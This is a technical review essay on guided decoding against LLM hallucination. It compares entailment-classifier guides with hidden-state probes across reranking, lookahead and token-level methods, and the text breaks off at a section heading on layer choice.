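# Guiding text generation away from hallucination: entailment classifiers compared with hidden-state probes

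## How a classifier can steer text generation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step how probable each possible next piece is. Some of what it writes is false or unsupported by the documents the user supplied, and researchers call both faults hallucination. One remedy is guided decoding, which doesn't require retraining the model. The model generates several possible continuations, a classifier called a guide scores them, and only the highest-scoring one stays in the text. The guide is usually a far smaller program than the model.

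The classifier that guides generation can be an entailment classifier, which takes the text and estimates whether the source supports it, or a hidden-state probe, which takes numbers that the language model computes internally while it writes. Both learn from labelled examples and can do well on similar examples but badly on others, so any comparison between them depends heavily on the data used.

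Better models still hallucinate. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and checked the models' claims against the cited sources. Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without. A common failure was citing a real, relevant source but inventing details about it. The benchmark is deliberately hard and contains many niche questions. On an older test about well-documented topics, models of the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates as low as about 1%.

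### From probabilities to text

The small pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. Choosing a token based on these probabilities is called decoding.

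Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same input yields the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "that" would drop out of the example. Some form of sampling is now the usual method for large language models.

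Beam search extends each of several partial texts by one token, keeps the most probable few, and repeats. With a beam width of one, it is the same as greedy decoding. It suits constrained tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output.

The choice of decoding method affects hallucination even without a guide. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared decoding methods on news summaries written by BART-large, a model tiny by current standards. On the CNN/DM news dataset, beam search scored 84, greedy decoding 70 and nucleus sampling 54 on an automatic measure of faithfulness (whether the source fully supports the summary). The gaps were much smaller on XSum, a second news dataset, where greedy decoding scored slightly higher than the other two.

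Their more useful finding for guidance is that, as the beam search widened, the most faithful candidate summary improved, but the one the model ranked first improved only slightly. Part of that gap must be an artefact, since the highest of ten noisy scores will beat a typical one even if the summaries are equally faithful. But human raters also found summaries more faithful when a faithfulness score had helped to choose them, so some of the gap is real. A guide could therefore help, because the model can often write the better text but does not rank it first.

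### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The stack has from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft chapter on transformers. For each token, each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers) called the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the hidden state from the last layer to score possible next tokens.

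Attention is the step in which a layer uses a weighted sum to mix information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. For example, when the model processes "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the weights on "chicken" and "road" are high because the pronoun could refer to either. A layer does this many times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called an attention head, has its own weights. LLaMA-2-7B, the model used in much of the evidence on guides, has 1,024 heads.

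A hidden-state probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict hallucination from the hidden states of the model it guides. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar classifier based on attention, specifically how strongly each head weights the source compared with the text generated so far. An entailment classifier uses neither the hidden states nor the attention weights of the model it guides.

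### Two kinds of hallucination

A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied source text does not support. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) give the example of a passage altered to say that humans have 2 chromosomes in total. Asked how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has, a model that relies on the passage answers 2. A model that answers 46 is right about biology but has still hallucinated in this sense, because the passage does not support its answer.

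A closed-book hallucination is a false statement that a model makes from memory, with no source supplied. For example, a model might be asked which colour lies between red and yellow in the spectrum and name a colour other than orange. Names for contextual hallucinations vary. Simhi and colleagues call them "open-book", Fan and colleagues call them "in-context", and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) calls them "intrinsic".

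Whether a guide should reward the answer 2 in the chromosome case, perverse as that looks, depends on the task. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage, while giving the current holder's name may be correct but has no support in it. Which answer is better depends on whether the question was about the world or the document. Fan and colleagues similarly complain that tests of contextual hallucination partly measure whether a model can follow an instruction to use only the given text.

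An entailment classifier needs a source text because it estimates whether a premise supports a hypothesis, and the source serves as the premise. If no source is supplied, a system can retrieve one, but the task then becomes contextual and the result is only as good as the retrieval. A hidden-state probe can run with or without a source, since the model computes hidden states either way. However, a probe that detects false memories may not detect failure to use a supplied document.

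A guide cannot add knowledge to the model. Simhi and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. They treated zero as a lack of knowledge, one to three as uncertain knowledge, and four or five as knowledge. They set the uncertain cases aside because their own method edits activations, and they doubted it could help there without outside knowledge. Those cases look the most promising for a guide that chooses among samples, because the correct answer is among the samples but isn't reliably the most likely one.

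### Where a guide can act

The simplest time to apply a classifier is after the model has finished generating. Wan and colleagues ran beam search with a beam of ten, scored the ten complete summaries, and kept the one rated most faithful. In this kind of reranking, the classifier scores whole texts, which is what most such classifiers were trained on. But because reranking happens only after generation, it can't remove an early mistake that all ten candidates share.

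A classifier can also be applied every few words. Chuang and colleagues sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, scored them, appended the highest-scoring one to the text, and repeated until the output was complete. This way, the classifier can reject a bad chunk before it affects later text. But it has to judge fragments, and the method still fails when none of the eight chunks is right.

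A classifier can steer generation most finely by guiding the choice of each token, but scoring unfinished text is a serious problem because half a sentence may not assert anything yet. Wan and colleagues report that current faithfulness measures work poorly on partial summaries, so they used lookahead. For each candidate token, the model provisionally writes the rest of the summary, and the classifier scores the completed version. In their example, the model ranks "World" above "British", but the summary that follows from "World" contains a hallucination, and lookahead changes the choice to "British". The alternative is to train a classifier on unfinished texts.

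Classifiers that read the model's internals face another obstacle when guiding the choice of a single token. Chuang and colleagues point out that all candidate tokens at a given step share the same attention pattern, so an attention-based classifier cannot tell them apart. The candidates also share the current hidden state, which the model computes before a token is chosen. Getting a separate hidden state for each candidate requires running each one through the model. Chunks avoid this problem because the model has already computed attention patterns and hidden states for each chunk while generating it.

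### The scoring rules and their origin

Most token-level methods rank candidates by one formula, which Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, state in general form:

score = log p(text so far, including the candidate | source) + α × g

Here p is the language model's probability, g is the guide's score, and α is a weight that the user sets. When α is zero, this is ordinary beam search, or greedy decoding if the beam width is one. Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, while the guide scores them 0.2 and 0.9. At α = 0.5 the totals are −0.41 and −0.75, so the first continuation wins. At α = 2 they are −0.11 and 0.60, so the second wins. Qiu and colleagues suggest setting α on held-out data, to measure how much writing quality falls with each gain in faithfulness.

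Chuang and colleagues use a simpler rule, which keeps the candidate with the highest g among C₁ to Cₖ. The formula leaves out the model's probability, but that probability still affects the result because the candidates are sampled from the model, so improbable text is seldom among them.

Classifier guidance was first used for goals other than truthfulness. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered the topic and sentiment of text from GPT-2 without retraining it. Its sentiment classifier was a single layer that read the model's activations. For each token, PPLM calculated and applied a small change to the stored activations that would make the classifier's output more favourable, repeated this step several times, and then sampled the token. These changes alone made the text unrealistic, so the method also included terms that kept it close to what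 the unmodified model would write. The log-probability in the general score serves the same purpose. PPLM could also rank finished samples, which is guided decoding in the narrower sense of choosing among candidates.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) changes the model's token probabilities rather than its activations. Its classifier reads the partial text and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, such as a topic or a formal tone. Yang and Klein trained it on every prefix of each example so that it could handle unfinished sentences. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given the attribute is proportional to the model's probability for the token times the classifier's probability for the attribute. Taking logarithms gives the general score, with α equal to 1 and g equal to the classifier's log-probability. To save time, *FUDGE* considers only the model's top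 200 tokens at each step.

Both papers built on earlier work. Dathathri and colleagues credit earlier "weighted decoding" with bags of words and discriminators. But later work tends to cite these two papers, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put both near the start of their chronology of guided decoding in *Beyond Tokens*.

FUDGE also includes an early comparison between classifiers that read text and classifiers that read activations. Yang and Klein asked for second lines to 154 Shakespearean couplets, each with the right metre, the right rhyme and a sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and PPLM never did. Yang and Klein guessed that the model's last hidden layer, which PPLM's classifier reads, does not hold rhyme and metre in an easily readable form, whereas their own classifiers worked from the raw text. The result settles little about hallucination, because rhyme is very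 different from faithfulness and the comparison involved only one layer, but it does show that a probe is limited by what its layer makes easy to read.

### Measuring a guide and moving it to new data

Researchers usually grade such classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random faithful item above a random hallucinated one. Suppose three faithful sentences get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two hallucinated ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The faithful sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier whose scores are all far too high can still reach 100%.

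An AUROC describes a classifier's performance only on the data used to measure it. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. For classifiers that guide text generation, there are four kinds of shift.

The most familiar change is a new subject domain. A classifier trained on news articles may be applied to medical guidelines, which contain terms and sentence forms that were not in its training data.

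A classifier can also be used on a different task from the one it was trained on. Chuang and colleagues trained their classifier on summaries of news stories and then used it to guide answers to questions. A summary makes several claims about a long article, while an answer may be a name or a date, so the typical errors differ.

Guided decoding makes it hard to score text in the same units the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on whole sentences has to score eight-token fragments, many of which stop mid-clause or join a supported phrase to an unsupported one.

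Finally, the text may come from a new generating model. Chuang and colleagues' classifier used 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B. To move it to the 13B version, which has 1,600 heads with no obvious matching to the first set, they had to fit a regression to translate one set into the other. Hidden-state probes have the same problem, because two models' vectors can differ in length and in what each position encodes. An entailment classifier can take any model's text without such a translation, although a newer model may make subtler mistakes than those in the classifier's training data.

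Several of these shifts often occur together. Selection causes another shift because it keeps text the guide scored highly, whether or not the score was correct.

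## Entailment classifiers as guides

In guided decoding, an entailment classifier takes the source text as its premise and what the language model has written as its hypothesis. Most of these classifiers assign a probability to each of three labels. Entailment means the premise supports everything in the hypothesis, contradiction means it rules out any part, and neutral covers all other cases. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the smaller facts that make up a sentence. The sentence is labelled a contradiction if any of its facts is contradicted, and neutral if none is contradicted but at least one lacks evidence.

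*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) quotes a short news item about an attack on the Linn Road on a Sunday, after which two men went to hospital. The item entails "Two men needed hospital treatment" and contradicts "The attack happened on a Monday". "The attackers carried baseball bats" is neutral. It may be true, since the reference summary published with the item mentions baseball bats, but the item itself doesn't support it. In a summary, both neutral and contradictory sentences are therefore failures. Eliav and colleagues merge the two labels into "not supported" when they need a yes-or-no answer, and most guides use only the entailment probability.

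The item comes from XSum. More than 70% of XSum's reference summaries contain something the article does not support, according to earlier work that Harary and colleagues cite. Models trained on those summaries learn to add such details, which is one reason XSum scores are so much lower than CNN/DM scores.

### Reranking whole summaries

The first to rerank summaries with entailment classifiers were Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. Their classifiers compared one sentence with another, so they needed a way to get from sentence pairs to a score for a summary S of a document D:

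score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max over d in D of N(d, sⱼ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the summary's sentences, d is a sentence of the document, and N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that d entails sⱼ. Each summary sentence gets its highest entailment probability from any document sentence, because one supporting sentence is enough. The summary's score is the average of these probabilities, because all of its sentences should have support.

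Both choices can produce misleading scores. A summary sentence that correctly combines two source sentences may get a low score, since neither source sentence entails it alone. Averaging can also hide a single fabrication. A summary whose sentences score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30 averages 0.75, so it ranks above one whose three sentences each score 0.74, even though the sentence scoring 0.30 is probably false. The crowd workers who judged the results were stricter and counted a whole summary as incorrect if it contained one incorrect sentence.

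Falke and colleagues tested five classifiers on CNN/DM articles. For the validation data, they took 200 articles, drew five candidate summaries for each, and kept the 107 articles that had at least one correct and one incorrect candidate. A perfect classifier would therefore have ranked a correct summary first for every article. In a second test, each classifier scored 373 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect sentence, both scored against the same source sentence.

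| Ranking by | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own order | 42.1% | – |
| Chance | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| DA | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | 16.1% |

BERT, the only pretrained transformer of the five models, was clearly the best reranker. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 25 times and did the reverse 10 times, but two-thirds of the errors remained.

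On test data, however, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29% when ESIM reranked 100 candidates for each article. This is weak evidence against entailment guides, though later papers often cite it as such. ESIM had come third of five on the validation data, although Wan and colleagues attribute the rise to the best-ranking model. Falke and colleagues used ESIM because they did not have the fine-tuned BERT model at the time. Reranking with ESIM also improved 11 summaries and worsened 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more often than not. For BERT's split of 25 improvements to 10 deteriorations, the probability is about one in sixty. The 2019 data therefore show a fairly solid gain for BERT, on articles selected to make a gain possible, and no clear effect in either direction for ESIM, a weaker classifier.

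The more lasting finding is that entailment classifiers can score an incorrect summary sentence above a correct one. One article reported that the home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his sudden death. A correct summary sentence said the home was built for the couple. An incorrect one read "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers gave the incorrect sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Only BERT scored the correct sentence higher, at 99%, while InferSent gave it 34%.

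Every word of the false sentence occurs in the source. Falke and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, a shortcut that works on many training examples. This is a problem when classifiers guide summarization, because summarizers often make errors by joining the subject of one clause to the object of another. The problem has persisted since the 2019 classifiers. Harary and colleagues examined 30 unsupported texts that their own classifier had accepted, and attributed a third of these errors to surface resemblance to the source.

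### Why unfinished sentences are hard to score

A guide that acts before the summary is finished has to score fragments. Both of the Fraser sentences begin with "The home was built for", and whether the source supports the sentence depends on whether the next word is "former" or "inspection". A classifier trained on full sentences has had little training on inputs that stop at "for", and none of its three labels obviously fits. The fragment's score therefore depends on incidental features, such as how many of its words occur in the source. Chuang and colleagues nevertheless used an entailment classifier to score their chunks in one comparison.

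Harary and colleagues propose a definition of entailment that does fit fragments. A source entails a fragment if it entails some sensible completion of that fragment. "The home was built for" therefore counts as entailed, but "The home was built for inspection" does not. They used this definition to test MiniTrue, an entailment classifier they had trained on full hypotheses. For fragments that stopped within roughly the first third of the sentence, its F1 score for spotting unsupported text was 4.9 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of unsupported fragments that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are right.) MiniTrue did better on longer fragments.

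Lookahead avoids the problem by giving the classifier a provisional completion, usually generated by greedy decoding, instead of the fragment. The score then depends partly on how the sentence was completed. If the completion of "The home was built for" happens to end in "inspection", the fragment gets a low score even though the error is in the completion. Harary and colleagues object that the score doesn't show which of the two contains the error.

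The objection holds if the aim is to detect errors as they appear. It matters less for choosing between tokens, because a token that usually leads the model into an error is a poor choice even if it is not itself wrong. How well lookahead works depends on how closely the provisional ending resembles the one the model would eventually write.

### Entailment inside beam search

Sridhar and Visser (2022) combined lookahead with an entailment classifier in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*. Their summarizer was BART-base, and their classifier was BART-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset. They used a beam width of five.

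1. For each partial summary in the beam, the summarizer proposes its ten most probable next tokens.
2. If the partial summary is still shorter than a set minimum, the tokens keep their ordinary probabilities. Very short beginnings name too few people and things to be worth checking, and their completions tend to come out alike.
3. Otherwise, the summarizer completes the text greedily after each of the ten tokens.
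4. The classifier takes the whole source as premise and the completed text as hypothesis, and returns an entailment probability.
5. The algorithm blends the two numbers as (1 − α) × token probability + α × entailment probability, with α set to 0.8.
6. It adds the blended value to the partial summary's running total, keeps the five best extended summaries, and sets aside any that are complete.
7. It repeats these steps until it has five complete summaries, and returns the one with the highest total.

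In step 3, plain greedy completion often produced the same ending whatever the partial summary said, which would have left the classifier with little to compare. Sridhar and Visser therefore adjusted the summarizer's attention during completion to favor source words related to those already written. One version masks the other source words. A second version, meant for summaries that rephrase a lot, only changes the attention weights.

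The blend in step 5 gives the classifier a great deal of power. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and its completion an entailment probability of 0.3, while another has 0.1 and 0.9. The blended values are 0.36 and 0.74, so the token that the summarizer considered six times less likely wins easily. The limit of ten candidates is what keeps out really improbable words. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two weights, but its worked example, in which α = 0 brings back the errors of ordinary beam search, agrees with the formula above.)

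The article in that example is about a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams, in which a 78-year-old man died. With α at 0, all five summaries in the beam said that Williams had died. At 0.2 and 0.8, none did, and most said that she was at fault for a crash that killed a man.

On 820 articles from each dataset, the results are less clear. On XSum, the second version of the method improved one SummaC score, which itself comes from an entailment model, from −0.358 to −0.279, and another rose slightly from 0.244 to 0.248. The score from FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially corrupted summaries, fell from 0.248 to 0.219 with that version but rose to 0.280 with the first. A measure based on questions and answers hardly changed. On CNN/DM, both versions scored worse than ordinary beam search on all four measures. Sridhar and Visser blame the measures, which disagree with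 one another across the two datasets, and base their argument on human ratings.

Four annotators rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The guided summaries averaged 3.48, compared with 3.37 for ordinary beam search, 3.32 for FactEdit (a method that corrects finished summaries) and 3.21 for Pinocchio (an earlier modification of beam search). The paper claims statistical significance only for the advantage over FactEdit and Pinocchio. The comparison with ordinary beam search isolates the effect of the guide, but that difference is small and may be due to chance.

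Two other results suggest that the classifier guides generation only weakly. First, the automatic scores on XSum were identical to four decimal places whether the algorithm reranked every two, four or eight tokens. Sridhar and Visser see this as a way to save time by reranking less often, but the scores would also match if reranking seldom changed the output. Second, on 2,000 XSum reference summaries, the classifier's average entailment score was 0.433 for summaries without invented entities, such as names, and 0.243 for summaries with them, but low scores were common in both groups.

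The guide also cannot help when the beam contains no good candidates. One article reported that Atletico Madrid had lost to a late goal by Charles, a Malaga striker. Ordinary beam search produced a summary that described a draw with "10-man Charles" and a goal by Cristiano Ronaldo. The guided summary correctly reported a defeat, but said that Atletico had lost to Charles at the Nou Camp, Barcelona's stadium.

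### Lookahead with a similarity score

The best human ratings for lookahead come from Wan and colleagues, who used the precision part of BERTScore, measured against the source, instead of an entailment model. It compares the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens, matches each summary token with the most similar source token, and averages the similarities. The score of Falke and colleagues also averages best matches, but BERTScore works on tokens and does not test whether one statement follows from another. Wan and colleagues chose it because it was fast and had agreed well with human judgments in earlier work.

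They looked ahead from only the five most probable tokens at each step and tuned the weight α in the general scoring rule to 25 on CNN/DM and 55 on XSum.

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, shows that the completions matter. On CNN/DM, greedy decoding had an error rate of 8.15% according to DAE, which checks the grammatical relations within a sentence against the source. Guiding decoding with the similarity score gave a rate of 8.19% when only the unfinished summary was scored and 5.70% when completed summaries were scored. On XSum, the three rates were 65.4%, 64.1% and 60.5%. Scoring unfinished summaries therefore helped little or not at all, even though the similarity score does not particularly need whole sentences.

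Human raters then judged 200 summaries per method. On XSum, they found no factual error in 43.5% of summaries from beam search alone, 49.5% with reranking, and 56.5% with lookahead. The share with major errors fell from 44.5% with beam search alone to 36.5% with reranking and 31.5% with lookahead. With samples of this size, chance could easily explain reranking's 6-point gain in error-free summaries but is unlikely to explain lookahead's 13-point gain. On CNN/DM, 98.0% of summaries from beam search alone were free of factual errors, which left almost no room for improvement, and both guided methods reached 98.5%.

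A summary can score high on both similarity and faithfulness simply by copying the source. Wan and colleagues checked for this on XSum. Compared with beam search, lookahead raised human-rated faithfulness by about 30% in relative terms and lowered a measure of rewording by about 7%, so copying probably explains only part of the gain. Raters also chose lookahead's summaries as the most informative more often than any other method's.

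For reranking, Wan and colleagues used a weighted sum of four automatic measures, with weights fitted to human judgments. They had found that ranking by a single measure mostly improves that measure, as their results for XSum show:

| Candidates ranked by | FactCC score | DAE error rate | QuestEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search's own order | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
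| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| BERTScore precision | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 |
| Weighted sum | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

Ranking by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but left the other two measures unchanged. One of these, QuestEval, compares answers to questions about the summary and the source. If the chosen summaries had become much more faithful, the other measures should have improved somewhat too. BERTScore precision did somewhat better by this test, since ranking by it cut DAE errors by seven points. The weighted sum scores well in every column, but it includes all three measures, so the human ratings are the only independent evidence for it.

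Lookahead is slow. On XSum, Wan and colleagues report 0.39 seconds per summary for greedy decoding, 0.77 for beam search with reranking and 3.00 for beam search with lookahead. To avoid this delay, they used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output. They trained a new BART-large model on both the guided decoder's summaries of the training articles and the original reference summaries, then ran it with greedy decoding. The student of the lookahead decoder took 0.49 seconds per summary and had a DAE error rate of 58.0%, compared with 52.5% for its teacher and 65.4% for an ordinary model with greedy decoding. The student therefore kept a little over half of its teacher's improvement and took about a sixth of the time.

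The process can be repeated, with each student serving as the next teacher. It started from a reranking decoder with an error rate of 56.3%, and the rate fell to 54.0% for the second student and 45.9% for the fifth. Over the five rounds, the students' overlap with the reference summaries fell from 36.6 to 33.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. Some of that drop may be desirable, since most XSum references contain unsupported details. But no human raters judged the students' summaries, and five rounds of training towards one automatic score could also lead a model to exploit flaws in that score.

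### Stronger checkers in 2025 and 2026

Entailment guides have since moved to newer language models. Harary and colleagues built one for models of the LLaMA 3 family with between one and eight billion parameters. At each step it scores the text so far plus each likely next token, and lowers the raw score of any token whose entailment probability p is below 0.5:

new score = old score + 5 × log(p / (1 − p))

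A token with p = 0.2 becomes about 1,000 (4⁵) times less likely relative to unpenalized tokens, and one with p = 0.45 becomes about 2.7 times less likely. Tokens with p above 0.5 keep their scores. In early experiments, the guide also raised the scores of well-supported tokens, and the summaries got visibly worse.

Their tests include lookahead with a real entailment classifier, which Wan and colleagues did not test. The results below are for the one-billion-parameter model on XSum. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences that another checker, MiniCheck, classified as supported.

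| Guide | Faithfulness | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 1.7 |
| MiniTrue with lookahead | 70.9% | 114.1 |
| MiniTrue on fragments | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| Classifier trained on fragments | 74.8% | 4.8 |

Surprisingly, the classifier in the third row, which was trained on full hypotheses, did slightly better on raw fragments than on completed texts. Wan and colleagues found the opposite with their similarity score. The two rows also differ in how the decoder uses the classifier's score, and a rule that only penalizes probable errors may be less affected when the classifier scores fragments inaccurately.

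With the eight-billion-parameter model, using MiniTrue on fragments lowered faithfulness on XSum from 81.5% to 79.7%, while the classifier trained on fragments raised it to 87.0%. A better model makes fewer mistakes for the guide to catch, so the guide's false alarms matter more. MiniCheck is also an entailment-type checker and might miss the same errors as the guide, but ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose with the fragment-trained guide, from 3.63 to 3.84 out of 5.

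Others have used newer checkers for reranking. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, sampled 16 candidate summaries and gave each two scores. The first came from FENICE or FIZZ, which split a summary into separate claims and test each against the source with an entailment model. The second used MENLI, another entailment-based metric, to measure how well the candidate agreed with 64 further samples from the same model. This second score is useful only if a fabrication appears in few of the samples, so it does not protect against an error that the model makes nearly every time.

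Human judges preferred the combined method's summaries. On the automatic measures, as in 2023, each component most improved the measure closest to it. On CNN/DM, reranking by FENICE alone raised the FIZZ score from 39.4 to 55.8. Giving agreement three-quarters of the weight lowered the FIZZ score to 52.4 but raised MENLI's entailment score from 6.0 to 10.4.

Entailment can also help when there is no source. *HalluCounter* (2025) samples several answers to a question, and if its classifier labels the set free of hallucination, it returns the answer with the highest entailment score. Otherwise it returns the answer with the lowest contradiction score among those labeled hallucinated, which is at best less wrong than the others.

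A reranker needs a checker that can pick the better of two texts about the same source. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested this in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* by inserting reversed claims and claims from the opposing side into summaries of political articles. AlignScore, a model trained to judge factual consistency, picked the more faithful summary 77% of the time and MiniCheck 75%. SummaC, the older entailment-based measure, did so 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A language model prompted to grade faithfulness had the highest correlation with the true scores but picked the better summary only 54% of the time, perhaps because coarse grades often tie.

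Ri and colleagues nevertheless reranked with a prompted language model, Qwen2.5-14B, and kept AlignScore for grading the results. Picking the best of nine summaries from Llama-3.1-8B worked better than having the model debate or revise its answers, in both human and automatic evaluations.

Checkers are now considerably better than the ones most of these guides use. Eliav and colleagues instructed language models to split a claim into parts, look for evidence for each part and then combine the verdicts. With these instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini classified 87% of claims correctly on a question-answering dataset and 82% on summaries, compared with 56% and 66% for MiniCheck. These results are for detection only, as o4-mini did not guide any generation. Because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, it would be very slow at judging single tokens, but reranking nine finished summaries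 would take only nine verdicts.

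## Hidden-state probes as guides, and the choice of layer

A hidden-state probe adds almost nothing to the cost of generating text, because the language model has already computed the vectors that the probe takes as input. The expense comes earlier, in training:

1. The language model responds to a set of prompts.
2. Human annotators or a stronger model label each output, or each part of it, as faithful or hallucinated.
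3. The language model processes each prompt and output once more, and a program saves the hidden state of every output token at one chosen layer.
4. The program averages these vectors over the whole output, a sentence or a chunk, which leaves one vector h.
5. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from h.

The finished probe is a single formula:

probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

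Here w · h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so its probe has 4,096 weights plus the constant. A guide keeps the candidate with the lowest probability of hallucination.

The average in step 4 covers only the output. *Grounding Probes* (2026) leaves out the source and the question because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage share those tokens. Its probe takes less than half a millisecond to run.

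Averaging the token vectors in a chunk can hide a single fabricated name. The formula is linear up to the final σ, so the total for the averaged vector equals the average of the tokens' separate totals. If the name is one token with a total of +6 and seven harmless tokens have −2 each, the average is −1 and the probability is only 27%, compared with over 99% for the name alone.

One remedy is to learn which tokens should count most. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) do this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* with an attention-pooling probe, in which each token's share of the average is proportional to exp(q · h), where q is a second learned vector. They had LLaMA-2-13B summarize CNN/DM articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would need changing,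 and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it. The table gives F1 scores for detecting responses that contain a hallucination, with probes trained and tested on the same task.

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags, at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Best method without a probe | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| A further human annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
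| Attention-pooling probe, best layer | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Attention-pooling probes, all layers | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The dialogue scores are inflated because 70% of those responses contained a hallucination, so flagging at random scored 0.79. On news, the best alternative to the probe was SummaC, the entailment-based measure. CH-Wang and colleagues tuned only SummaC's threshold on this data, while the probe learned from thousands of labelled summaries by the same model. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of those labels as well as that of hidden states. The probes had more difficulty detecting contradictions of the source than statements the source neither supports nor contradicts.

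### Simple and complex probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an influential early probe that was far larger than a logistic regression. It was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or about 1.1 million weights for a 4,096-number state. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. There was no source text, so this was a test of closed-book knowledge. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was 71% accurate, compared with 53% for asking the model directly after showing it five examples.

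The extra complexity now looks unnecessary, at least for whole answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran three models with seven or eight billion parameters on correct and hallucinated answers from three datasets, and took the hidden state at the last token. They computed the difference between the average state for hallucinated answers and the average state for correct ones, and called this direction the mean shift. A classifier that used only a state's position along this direction had an AUROC of 83.4%.

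Logistic regression on the full state reached 95.2% with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, and 92.8% without it. A probe with about 4,000 weights can fit accidental patterns in a dataset of similar size, and the smallest of the three datasets had 4,135 examples.

Lee and colleagues also report that detection fell to chance when they removed the mean-shift direction from the states. This is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems, because removing the direction makes the two groups' averages identical, and a logistic regression can't separate groups with identical averages, however much they differ in other ways. Better evidence is that replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.2 points. None of twelve more elaborate designs did better, and a network of Azaria and Mitchell's type reached 91.9%. A probe restricted to three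 directions beat the full logistic regression only with 200 or fewer labelled examples.

All those answers came from the datasets, whereas a guide scores text that its own model has just written. In a pilot on answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B, the mean-shift direction learned from dataset answers had an AUROC of 47.7%, which is no better than guessing. Developers should therefore train the probe on the output of the model it will guide. Simple probes may also be less accurate than neural networks at labeling single tokens. Lee and colleagues mention other work in which neural networks beat linear probes at this, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a small transformer for tokens and attention pooling for longer spans.

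### Choosing a layer

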